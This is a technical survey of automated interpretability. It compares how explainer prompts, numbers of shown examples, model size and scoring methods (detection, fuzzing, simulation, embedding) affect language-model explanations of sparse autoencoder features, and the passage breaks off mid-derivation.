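# How prompts, example sampling and model size affect automated explanations of sparse autoencoder features

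## How a feature gets an explanation and a score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. The language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. The individual entries in the list, called neurons, rarely have a simple meaning because most respond to several unrelated kinds of text. An SAE converts the list into many thousands of units called features, only a few of which are non-zero on any one token, and rebuilds the original list from those few as closely as it can. Many features respond to something a person can recognise. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to "she", "her" and other words indicating a woman.

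Training doesn't label an SAE's features, and there can be millions of them, too many for people to explain by hand, so researchers use language models. One model, the explainer, reads excerpts in which a feature fires and writes a short explanation of what the feature responds to. Another model, the scorer, uses that explanation to predict where the feature fires in other excerpts. The explanation's score measures how well these predictions match where the feature actually fires.

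Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, before it was used on SAEs. They applied it to single neurons, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, but a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which means that, by GPT-4's scoring, the explanation covers most of what the neuron does when it fires most strongly. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a cheaper version for SAE features, which grew into the open-source library Delphi. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), these two systems dominate current practice.

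### One feature through the pipeline

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a feature that responds to words about going back. The first step is to run the language model and its SAE over a large body of text and record the value of every feature on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, cut into stretches of 256 tokens. Nearly all the recorded values are zero. A feature's non-zero values, ordered from weakest to strongest, form its activation distribution. In the largest SAE they used for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, about 30% of the features in an average layer fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired, which left the explainer with no examples of them to work from.

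The next step is to select the shown examples, which are the excerpts the explainer receives. For the "going back" feature, these include "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Researchers must decide how many excerpts to show, how long to make them, and whether to take them from the strongest activations or from the whole distribution, which can change what the explanation says. In the prompt, delimiters mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and a list after each excerpt gives the strength of each activation. The explainer's answer for this feature begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds that these words often indicate a return or a reversal.

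The scorer then receives the explanation and a set of test excerpts, some in which the feature fires and some in which it does not. Published pipelines differ in how they pick both kinds. The scorer sees five excerpts at a time, in shuffled order, and marks each one 1 if it predicts that the feature fires and 0 if not. The software compares these predictions with the recorded activations and calculates the feature's score from the results over many excerpts. Researchers can then report the median or mean score over many features as a result for the whole SAE.

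The corpus, the shown examples, the prompt and the explainer model can all change the wording of the explanation, and therefore its score. The test examples, the scorer model and the type of score are used only after the explanation is written, so they can change only its score. The corpus normally supplies the test examples too, so it can also affect the score directly. If a new prompt raises the score while everything downstream stays fixed, the explanations have changed in a way that helps the scorer on those test examples. A higher score from a new scorer gives no information about the explanations, because their wording is unchanged.

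### Four ways of scoring

An explanation can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" covers every activation but also matches a lot of text where the feature doesn't fire (high recall, low precision). One that mentions "stop" after "don't" is right wherever it applies but misses the cases with "won't" (high precision, low recall). Common scores differ in how well they detect these failures.

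For a **detection score**, the scorer sees whole excerpts with nothing marked and says of each whether the feature fires anywhere in it. The result is usually a balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating excerpts accepted} + \text{share of non-activating excerpts rejected}\right)$$

A scorer that accepts everything gets 1 on the activating excerpts and 0 on the others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A scorer that guesses also gets 0.5 on average. When a test set has equal numbers of both kinds of excerpt, balanced accuracy equals the share of correct answers. The name "detection" does not always refer to this measure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) computes detection as an area under a curve (explained below under embedding scores), which also has a chance level of 0.5 but can give a different number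 for the same answers.

A **fuzzing score** measures how well an explanation identifies the tokens on which a feature fires. The scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In a correct item, the marked tokens are those on which the feature fires. To make an incorrect item, EleutherAI's first version took an activating excerpt and marked random tokens on which the feature did not fire, using the same number of marks as an average excerpt. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

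A **simulation score** asks for more. The scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths $\hat{a}_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens of all test excerpts taken together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The simulation score runs from −1 to 1, with chance at 0, so a score of 0.5 is respectable, whereas a detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

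An **embedding score** comes from comparing vectors, without prompting a language model. An embedding model turns the explanation and each test excerpt into vectors, and the similarity between the explanation's vector and an excerpt's serves as the prediction. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt is closer to the explanation than a randomly chosen non-activating one.

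Researchers choose which scores to report largely based on cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and 100 test examples per feature costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Embedding costs about $50 for the same number of features.

The chance levels assume that nothing except the explanation reveals the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that this assumption can fail badly for fuzzing. In the fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, most activating excerpts have the strongest token exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the explanation and accepts an item whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features of GPT-2 small, compared with 0.838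 for the language models that had scored those items. The runs do not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software; with the marks in the incorrect items placed at random instead, the rule still reached 0.880. In the few items where the shortcut and the right answer disagree, there was no sign that the language models had used the shortcut. The finding therefore does not show that those scores are wrong, but it does mean that 0.5 is the baseline only for a test set without such cues. Scoring a deliberately mismatched explanation on the same items is a useful check, though it reveals a shortcut only if the scorer uses it.

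### The test bed behind many of the numbers

Much of the evidence on individual pipeline settings comes from one set of experiments by Paulo and colleagues, first released in October 2024 and then presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They varied one setting at a time on a little over 500 features. For most comparisons, the features come from an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the residual stream (the running representation that each layer reads and adds to) of Gemma 2 9B. By default, the explainer gets 40 examples of 32 tokens each. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, compressed to 4-bit precision, is both explainer and scorer. The scorer tests each explanation on 100 activating examples, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 non-activating ones.

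These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The results are good evidence about how the settings compare for a model of that class, but weaker evidence about where the gains level off for a current model. The setup is still in use, though. The documentation of Delphi, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, still gives a 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B as the default explainer in version 0.1.3.

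Paulo and colleagues also scored random explanations, which gives a practical baseline for the scores. The table gives medians over features, with the interquartile range (the range that holds the middle half of the features) in brackets.

| Score | Chance level | Random explanation | Explanation by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.5 | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) |
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
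| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) |
| Simulation | 0 | −0.02 (−0.02–0.00) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |

For fuzzing and detection, the standard pipeline's median score is about 0.25 higher than that of a random explanation. If a setting changes the median by 0.03, that is roughly an eighth of this difference, which is a more helpful comparison than 0.03 out of 1.

The scores measure different qualities. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues report a Spearman correlation (a correlation of rankings) of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation and 0.28 between embedding and simulation. For example, one feature fires mostly on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because", and its explanation describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. When "is" is marked, the scorer readily judges that the mark fits, and the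 fuzzing score is 0.9. When nothing is marked, almost any English sentence might fit the explanation, and the detection score is 0.43, below chance. Another feature fires on parts of web addresses. Its fuzzing score is 0.97 because the scorer can tell whether a mark is on a web address, but its simulation score is 0.19 because the scorer cannot tell which part of the address the feature fires on. A pipeline setting that improves one score can therefore leave another unchanged.

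### What a higher score is worth

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of the explanations. Raters saw an explanation next to an excerpt and chose among four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" up to a full description of the activating tokens. The comparison covered 81 explanations and 700 excerpts, with at least five excerpts per feature. The Spearman correlation between score and average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding.

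These correlations are rough because they come from only 81 explanations. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so the order of the top three scores is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that embedding does worse than fuzzing. A setting that clearly raises the fuzzing or detection score has probably produced explanations that people would also rate higher, whereas a gain in the embedding score alone is weak evidence of this. Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in the rankings unaccounted for. The rating scale also has no option for an explanation that fits the text in front of the rater but would fit far too much other text as well, so agreement with raters is weak evidence that a score catches explanations that are too broad.

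*Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which interpretability researchers wrote explanations themselves, using Neuronpedia, test prompts and steering (turning a feature up and observing the model's output). The experts' explanations scored 58%, while Delphi's scored 84%. The post presents this as weak evidence that the quality of the features themselves limits how high scores can go. It could equally be that people who experiment with steering describe what a feature does to the output, which detection and fuzzing don't measure. If so, a high score shows that an explanation predicts where a feature fires, but it may not reflect everything an expert understands about the feature.

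Agreement with human judgement is a question of validity. Van der Ben and colleagues separately consider reliability, which is whether a feature gets the same score when someone repeats the measurement, and regard it as a precondition for any claim of validity.

### How to read a gap between two medians

Most of the published comparisons take the form of two medians, say 0.76 under one setting and 0.75 under another. The interquartile range gives a quick way to judge such a gap. If scores are close to normally distributed across features, their standard deviation is the interquartile range divided by 1.35. The standard error of a median, meaning how far it would typically move if one drew a fresh sample of features, is then about 1.25 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of features. For fuzzing in the test bed:

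$$\text{SE}_{\text{median}} \approx 1.25 \times \frac{0.19/1.35}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.008$$

The difference between two such medians, treated as independent, has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single median, or about 0.011. By convention, a gap must exceed about twice that, or 0.022, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A gap of 0.01 is within the noise and a gap of 0.05 is outside it, but a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 calls for caution. Detection scores vary a little more, so their threshold is about 0.025. Some comparisons, including those with human-written explanations, use only 100 features, which raises the threshold for fuzzing scores to just under 0.05.

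The rule assumes that scores are close to normally distributed and that features are independent. The first assumption is tolerable here, because the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.09 below the median to 0.10 above it. The second is more doubtful, because an SAE often splits one concept over several similar features, and 500 features that partly repeat each other carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. The rule also should not be applied to the simulation column of the table, because the interquartile range printed there, 0.28 to 0.32, may not measure the spread across features. It is hard to reconcile with the single features that Paulo and colleagues discuss, whose simulation scores run from 0.04 to 0.73.

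The rule also doesn't apply to single features. With 200 test examples, a detection score near 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.03 from the finite number of answers alone, and the real uncertainty is probably greater. Guessing on 200 excerpts would put half the features between 0.48 and 0.52, yet the scores for random explanations in the test bed spread from 0.45 to 0.58. A difference of 0.05 is therefore reliable between the medians of two settings but means very little between two particular features.

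Comparing the same features under both settings gives a more precise answer. Some features are easy to explain under any setting and others are hard under all of them, and this shared variation cancels when one subtracts a feature's score under setting B from its score under setting A. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets out the calculation for average scores on language-model benchmarks, where questions take the place of features:

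$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

If the fuzzing scores under two settings correlate at 0.8 across the 500 features, using paired differences reduces the standard error of the difference between the two means from about 0.009 to 0.004. A gap of 0.01 is then about 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends publishing the paired differences. Paulo and colleagues could have reported them because they used a common test bed, but their tables give only medians and interquartile ranges. A gap of 0.01 in those tables therefore leaves open whether the setting makes a difference.

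## What the explainer's prompt asks for

The prompt is the explainer's only source of information about a feature. A typical prompt has instructions, a few worked examples (sample features with the answer filled in), text examples for the feature being explained with the active tokens marked, and a required answer format. Some researchers add activation values, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or list the tokens that the feature makes the language model more likely to write next. Any of these could change an explanation, but researchers often change several at once, which makes it hard to tell which one had an effect.

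Paulo and colleagues use a fairly typical prompt. They instruct the explainer to summarise the pattern in one short explanation, and they discourage listing individual tokens. The explanation must go on the last line, after a fixed tag, so that software can find it. One worked example has three excerpts, with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked, and the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The examples for the feature being explained follow in the same layout.

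### Marking the active tokens

In OpenAI's original prompt, Bills and colleagues put each token on its own line, with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10 beside it. This gives the explainer every activation but breaks up the text, so it could miss a phrase or topic that is obvious in running prose. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, tried four layouts that read more naturally on neurons of GPT-2 XL. They kept the same worked examples and changed only the layout of these and of the examples shown for each neuron. Five of the authors also rated the explanations from 1 to 5, without knowing which layout had produced each one.

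| Layout | Tokens per prompt | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 explains | Simulation score, GPT-4 explains | Human rating, GPT-3.5 explains | Human rating, GPT-4 explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token list | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Plain excerpt, then a list of active tokens | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
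| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Brackets and list with activation values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, every new layout beat the original. The best was the plain excerpt followed by a list, which raised the mean simulation score by 0.04, about ten standard errors. Raters picked its explanation as the best of the five in 32.5% of cases, against 14.2% for the original. With GPT-4, the differences nearly disappeared, and raters picked explanations from these two layouts equally often. A readable layout seems to help mainly when the explainer is weak. The saving in tokens is the same for both explainers.

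EleutherAI's pipeline adopted the highlighted-text layout, for which Paulo and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues. There appears to be no equally clean comparison of the two layouts on SAE features.

### Activation values and step-by-step reasoning

Activation values could help the explainer distinguish central examples of a feature from marginal ones. Step-by-step reasoning could help it identify how the active tokens relate to the surrounding text, but could also lead it to collect irrelevant details. Paulo and colleagues tested both on their test bed. The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

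| Score | With activation values (default) | Without activation values | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.73 (0.60–0.84) | 0.73 (0.61–0.85) |
| Embedding | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.68 (0.58–0.79) | 0.65 (0.55–0.75) |

The gaps between prompts in fuzzing and detection scores are at most 0.01, well within the noise for 500 features. Without activation values, the lower quartile for detection falls from 0.63 to 0.60. This may mean the values help mainly on features that are hard to explain, but the change is too small to rely on. With step-by-step reasoning, the embedding score drops by 0.03, which is just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

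When reasoning step by step, the explainer first lists up to five marked words and looks for a pattern in them, then notes what the texts have in common, and finally forms a hypothesis. The reasoning in the worked example ends with a check for a missed pattern and adds that all the texts are positive. This may encourage the explainer to add a property whether or not the feature depends on it. EleutherAI had a similar result in 2024 with SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. Extra information brought no significant gain, and the explainer tended to overthink and give vague explanations. EleutherAI suspected that the explainer's size and compression might be the cause. Neither test is strong evidence about current models trained to reason at length.

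Individual explanations can change even when the median score stays nearly the same. If a new prompt raised half the features' scores by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1, the median could stay where it was. Paulo and colleagues publish no paired differences, but an embedding model gives the same explanation the same score every time, as long as the test examples are the same. The lower median embedding score, and the fall in the upper quartile from 0.80 to 0.75, therefore suggest that step-by-step reasoning changed many explanations while the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76. When Van der Ben and colleagues changed the corpus, mean detection scores on the small model Pythia-160M similarly stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while the scores of individual features changed a great deal.

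### Worked examples and the other FADE comparisons

Worked examples show the explainer how specific an answer should be, which is difficult to convey in instructions. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, varied their number, along with several other settings. They used four measures of their own, all of which run from 0 to 1:

- Clarity: a language model writes new text from the explanation, and the measure is how well the feature's activations separate this text from ordinary text.
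- Responsiveness: a language model judges which natural excerpts express the explanation, and the measure is how well the activations separate these from the rest.
- Purity: on the same judged excerpts, the measure is how far the strongest activations are confined to those that express the explanation.
- Faithfulness: researchers scale the feature up or down while the model writes, and the measure is how much more often the explained concept appears.

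Clarity and responsiveness both equal $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$, where AUC is the area under the curve used for embedding scores. A feature whose activations separate the two groups no better than chance therefore scores about 0.

The comparisons cover 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, mostly from an SAE with about 16,000 features. By default, the explainer gets two worked examples and 15 sentences drawn at random from the 1,000 that activate the feature most strongly.

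| What varies | Setting | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Brackets | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| | Tokens with numbers | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Worked examples | 0 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| | 1 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| | 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| | 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
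| | 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Shown examples | 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | 15 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| | 50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Explainer | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
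| | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| SAE size | 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| | 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE size, Neuronpedia's explanations | 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| | 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Puri and colleagues report no standard errors for these means, but *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 0.34 to 0.40 for clarity on SAE features of the same model. With that spread and 1,000 features per setting, two independent means must differ by roughly 0.035 to be distinguishable from chance. The increase in clarity from 0.53 without worked examples to 0.60 with five is well above this threshold, but going from five to 20 adds only 0.01. Using 20 worked examples raises the cost from $2.13 to $5.09 per 1,000 features. The faithfulness scores are little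 help in comparing these prompts, because the default setting's score varies from 0.16 to 0.21 across Puri and colleagues' comparisons.

Puri and colleagues note that Choi and colleagues (2024) found no such benefit from worked examples on neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggest that the type of unit or the content of the examples could explain the disagreement.

Giving the explainer numbers instead of brackets raised clarity by 0.02, which Puri and colleagues call not statistically significant. The brackets already gave some indication of strength, because strong and weak activations were marked with different brackets. For neurons in the same layer, clarity was 0.67 with either format, while responsiveness rose from 0.74 to 0.76 and purity from 0.61 to 0.64. Showing 50 examples instead of five also improved the neurons' scores a little, raising clarity from 0.63 to 0.69, responsiveness from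 0.72 to 0.77 and purity from 0.59 to 0.62. Replacing a very small explainer made a far bigger difference than any of these changes, partly because Llama 3.2 1B often failed to follow the required output format.

The larger SAE did worse on every measure, with both Puri and colleagues' explanations and those on Neuronpedia. Puri and colleagues suspect that its features are narrower, so text generated from a roughly correct explanation no longer activates them. In an example of this problem from the smaller SAE, the explanation names the token "self" in object-oriented code, but the feature fires on only some instances of "self". The explanation scores 0.93 on responsiveness but low on clarity. Data preparation also accounts for part of the drop. Splitting the corpus into sentences removed the line breaks, so the explainer had to explain line-break features from unrelated text.

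### Adding the tokens that a feature promotes

The shown examples reveal where a feature fires but not what it does to the model's next word. Researchers can estimate this effect without running the model:

$$\text{promotion scores} = W_U\,W_D[f]$$

Here $W_D[f]$ is the direction that feature $f$ adds to the model's activity, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts activity into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The feature most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest scores.

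Adding a feature's promoted tokens to the prompt brought EleutherAI no significant gain in detection or fuzzing scores, but its post describes a Pythia feature whose explanation depended on them. The feature fired on unrelated function words and punctuation, and the explainer at first found no pattern. After seeing that the promoted tokens included "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its answer to include female pronouns. A detection score can't properly reflect the value of such an explanation, because the scorer would have to work out from the earlier text whether the model is about to promote a female pronoun. The lack of a gain is therefore weak evidence against including promoted tokens.

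Puri and colleagues tried using the ten tokens that a feature most promotes as its explanation, without an explainer. Faithfulness rose from 0.21 with their usual explanations to 0.29, but clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38, responsiveness from 0.78 to 0.65 and purity from 0.69 to 0.61. For example, one feature fires most strongly on "into trouble", which the usual explanation captures, but it promotes words such as "troubles", "difficulties" and "problems", which describe its effect better.

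Paulo and colleagues also wrote a separate prompt that covers only a feature's effects on the model's output. It contains ten passages, each cut off at the first token on which the feature fires, and lists the tokens whose probability rises most when the researchers increase the feature's activation. Explanations from this prompt worked slightly better for features with low fuzzing scores. Some features that look uninterpretable under the standard prompt may therefore have a clear meaning that the explainer cannot find from that prompt.

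### Replacing prose with a structured language

An explainer that writes free prose can qualify its answer, but it can also pad it, and it can word the same pattern in many ways. Boggust and colleagues instead required a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches a word in all its forms, and a "field" matches anything in a category, such as colours. The explainer can combine these in sequence or as alternatives, and restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", the explanation is the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m.".

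Boggust and colleagues compared this with two prose prompts from Neuronpedia, one based on OpenAI's token list and the other on EleutherAI's highlighted text. They used 100 features per layer from three SAEs, with GPT-4o mini as explainer and scorer. The structured explanations had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 for the token list and 139 for highlighted text. The structured explanations were also more repeatable. Given a new sample of examples for the same feature, the explainer produced an identical explanation 33.6% of the time with the structured prompt, 12.2% with the token list and 0% with highlighted text, though an exact match is a strict test for a long sentence.

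Boggust and colleagues conclude that structured explanations are as accurate as prose, but their results support this mainly for clarity. On the smaller Gemma SAE, structured explanations had a mean clarity of 0.57, close to the 0.59 for highlighted text. They scored lower on detection (0.79 against 0.86), fuzzing (0.77 against 0.86) and purity (0.58 against 0.77). Some of the shortfall may come from the scorer, which had only a short description of the structured language and sometimes misinterpreted it. The prompts also differ in the number of examples shown (ten for the structured language, five for the token list, 20 for highlighted text) and in how strongly a token must activate before it is marked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of output form.

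To check whether the results depended on the model, Boggust and colleagues repeated the comparison on 520 features of GPT-2 small, using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer.

| Prompt | Model | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token list | GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
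| Highlighted text | GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Structured language | GPT-4o mini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

They report that the relative results did not change, and highlighted text comes first on every measure with both models. But the token list gained the most from the stronger model. Its clarity rose by 0.14, and it overtook the structured language on responsiveness. Lee and colleagues had found the same pattern on neurons, where the token list handicapped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. The agreement is only suggestive, because GPT-4o replaced the scorer as well as the explainer.

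A small user study found that the output form has effects the scores don't measure. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read an explanation and write three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. On 9 of 12 features, readers of the structured explanation separated the two at least as well as readers of prose. One feature fires on forms of "expected to", and its prose explanation added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant took anticipation to be a requirement and wrote a "near miss" that strongly activated the feature. Short explanations could also mislead. Given only the field "days of the week", many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature because it fires on weekdays within full sentences.

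### Parts that nobody has tested on their own

Across these studies, the evidence for each part of the prompt is as follows.

| Part of the prompt | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of worked examples | Tested | Tested |
| Activation values | Tested | Tested |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Tested | Not tested |
| Promoted output tokens | Tested | Not tested |
| Output form | Tested only with other changes | Not tested |
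| Token list or highlighted text | Tested only with other changes | Tested |
| Plain excerpt with a list of active tokens, no values | Not tested | Tested |
| Wording of the instructions | Tested only with other changes | Not tested |
| Content of the worked examples | Not tested | Not tested |
| Length limit | Not tested | Not tested |
| Permission to give no explanation | Not tested | Not tested |

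Some of the untested parts could matter. The language models in these studies process text from left to right, so a feature's activation on a token cannot depend on later words. Puri and colleagues' prompt states this, but the prompt that Paulo and colleagues print does not. In Neuronpedia's version of EleutherAI's prompt, the answer to one worked example ends with "sometimes preceding a quotation mark", which describes text the model had not yet processed when the feature fired. Such an explanation can still predict activations, because earlier words often make a quotation mark likely, but it is misleading about what the feature responds to.

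Puri and colleagues also allow the explainer to answer "NO CONCEPT FOUND" when the examples have nothing in common. Without that option, the explainer has to propose a concept anyway, so the average score probably includes more vague explanations. Paulo and colleagues think shorter explanations are generally more useful, but they don't factor length into any of their scores. If extra detail helps the scorer, a prompt that asks for brevity will get lower scores even when readers would prefer its explanations.

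The only evidence on the wording of the instructions comes from a comparison of whole pipelines. On the smaller SAE, the explanations by Puri and colleagues have a clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia's, a larger gap than between using no worked examples and using 20. Puri and colleagues describe the differences between the two methods as minor and attribute them to the prompt and data preparation. However, they had refined their prompt by studying FADE's results, partly on the same layer used in the comparison, so some of the gap may reflect a prompt fitted to the measure. Van der Ben and colleagues found that even rewording a finished explanation without changing its meaning made fuzzing scores unreliable, though it affected detection scores much less.

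## How many examples are shown, how long they are and what text they come from

The explainer can only describe patterns that appear in its examples, whatever the prompt asks for. Researchers choose how many excerpts to show, how long each one is and which corpus they come from. The corpus also determines which features get an explanation.

### The number of shown examples

Paulo and colleagues varied the number of examples from 10 to 60 on their test bed. The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

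| Score | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples (default) | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) |
| Detection | 0.71 (0.58–0.82) | 0.72 (0.60–0.84) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) |
| Embedding | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 0.66 (0.54–0.76) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.68 (0.57–0.79) |

Going from 10 examples to 40 raises the fuzzing and detection scores by 0.03, slightly more than chance would readily produce with 500 features. The drop of 0.01 between 40 and 60 examples is well within the noise. The fuzzing gain is mostly among low-scoring features, with the lower quartile rising by 0.05 and the upper quartile by only 0.01. Extra examples may therefore help mainly when a few excerpts don't make the pattern obvious.

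Many pipelines still show fewer than 40 examples. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten, as does *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which takes the five strongest and five random ones from the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 30, with the ten strongest and five from each quarter of the activation distribution. If the test-bed figures carry over, showing ten examples instead of 40 loses about an eighth of the difference between a standard explanation and a random one.

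Cost is a weak reason to show so few examples. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features with 40 examples each costs $200. This looks too low, since the excerpts alone contain 1.28 billion tokens, which would cost about $440 at the price per token implied by their scoring estimates. But even $440 is small compared with the roughly $5,900 that detection scoring would cost for the same features.

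### The chance of missing a rare pattern

Suppose a feature has a second meaning that accounts for a share $p$ of its activating excerpts. If researchers draw $n$ excerpts independently at random, the chance that the explainer sees no example of this meaning is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

For instance, one feature described earlier fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If "won't" accounted for 5% of its activating excerpts, more than half of random ten-excerpt samples would contain no examples of it.

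| Shown examples | No example of a 5% meaning | At most one example of a 5% meaning | No example of a 1% meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 40% | 67% |
| 60 | 5% | 19% | 55% |

It takes 59 examples to have a 95% chance of including a 5% meaning, and 299 for a 1% meaning.

The middle column matters because an explainer may not use every example it is shown. Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer to describe what the examples have in common and allow it to ignore uninformative ones. An explainer that follows these instructions could reasonably leave out a pattern that occurs once in 40 excerpts.

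The calculation also assumes that the excerpts are independent draws from all of a feature's activations. Examples from the strongest activations are often nearly identical, as *SAE Interprets MoE* notes, so ten of them may give only as much information as two or three independent ones. If a feature's second meaning produces only weak activations, showing more of the strongest examples may never reveal it.

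### Why scores stop rising

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of more examples "seems to saturate, at least with the explainer model we used". The qualification matters because a 2024 model may have had trouble combining 60 excerpts into one short explanation. The length of the prompt was probably not the problem, since 60 excerpts of 32 tokens total only 1,920 tokens, plus the lists of activation values.

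Scores could also level off with a perfect explainer. If an explanation omits a meaning with share $p$, the scorer wrongly rejects at most a share $p$ of the activating test excerpts, which lowers balanced accuracy by at most $p/2$. For an explainer that uses everything it sees, the expected gain in detection score from showing 40 examples instead of 10 is therefore at most

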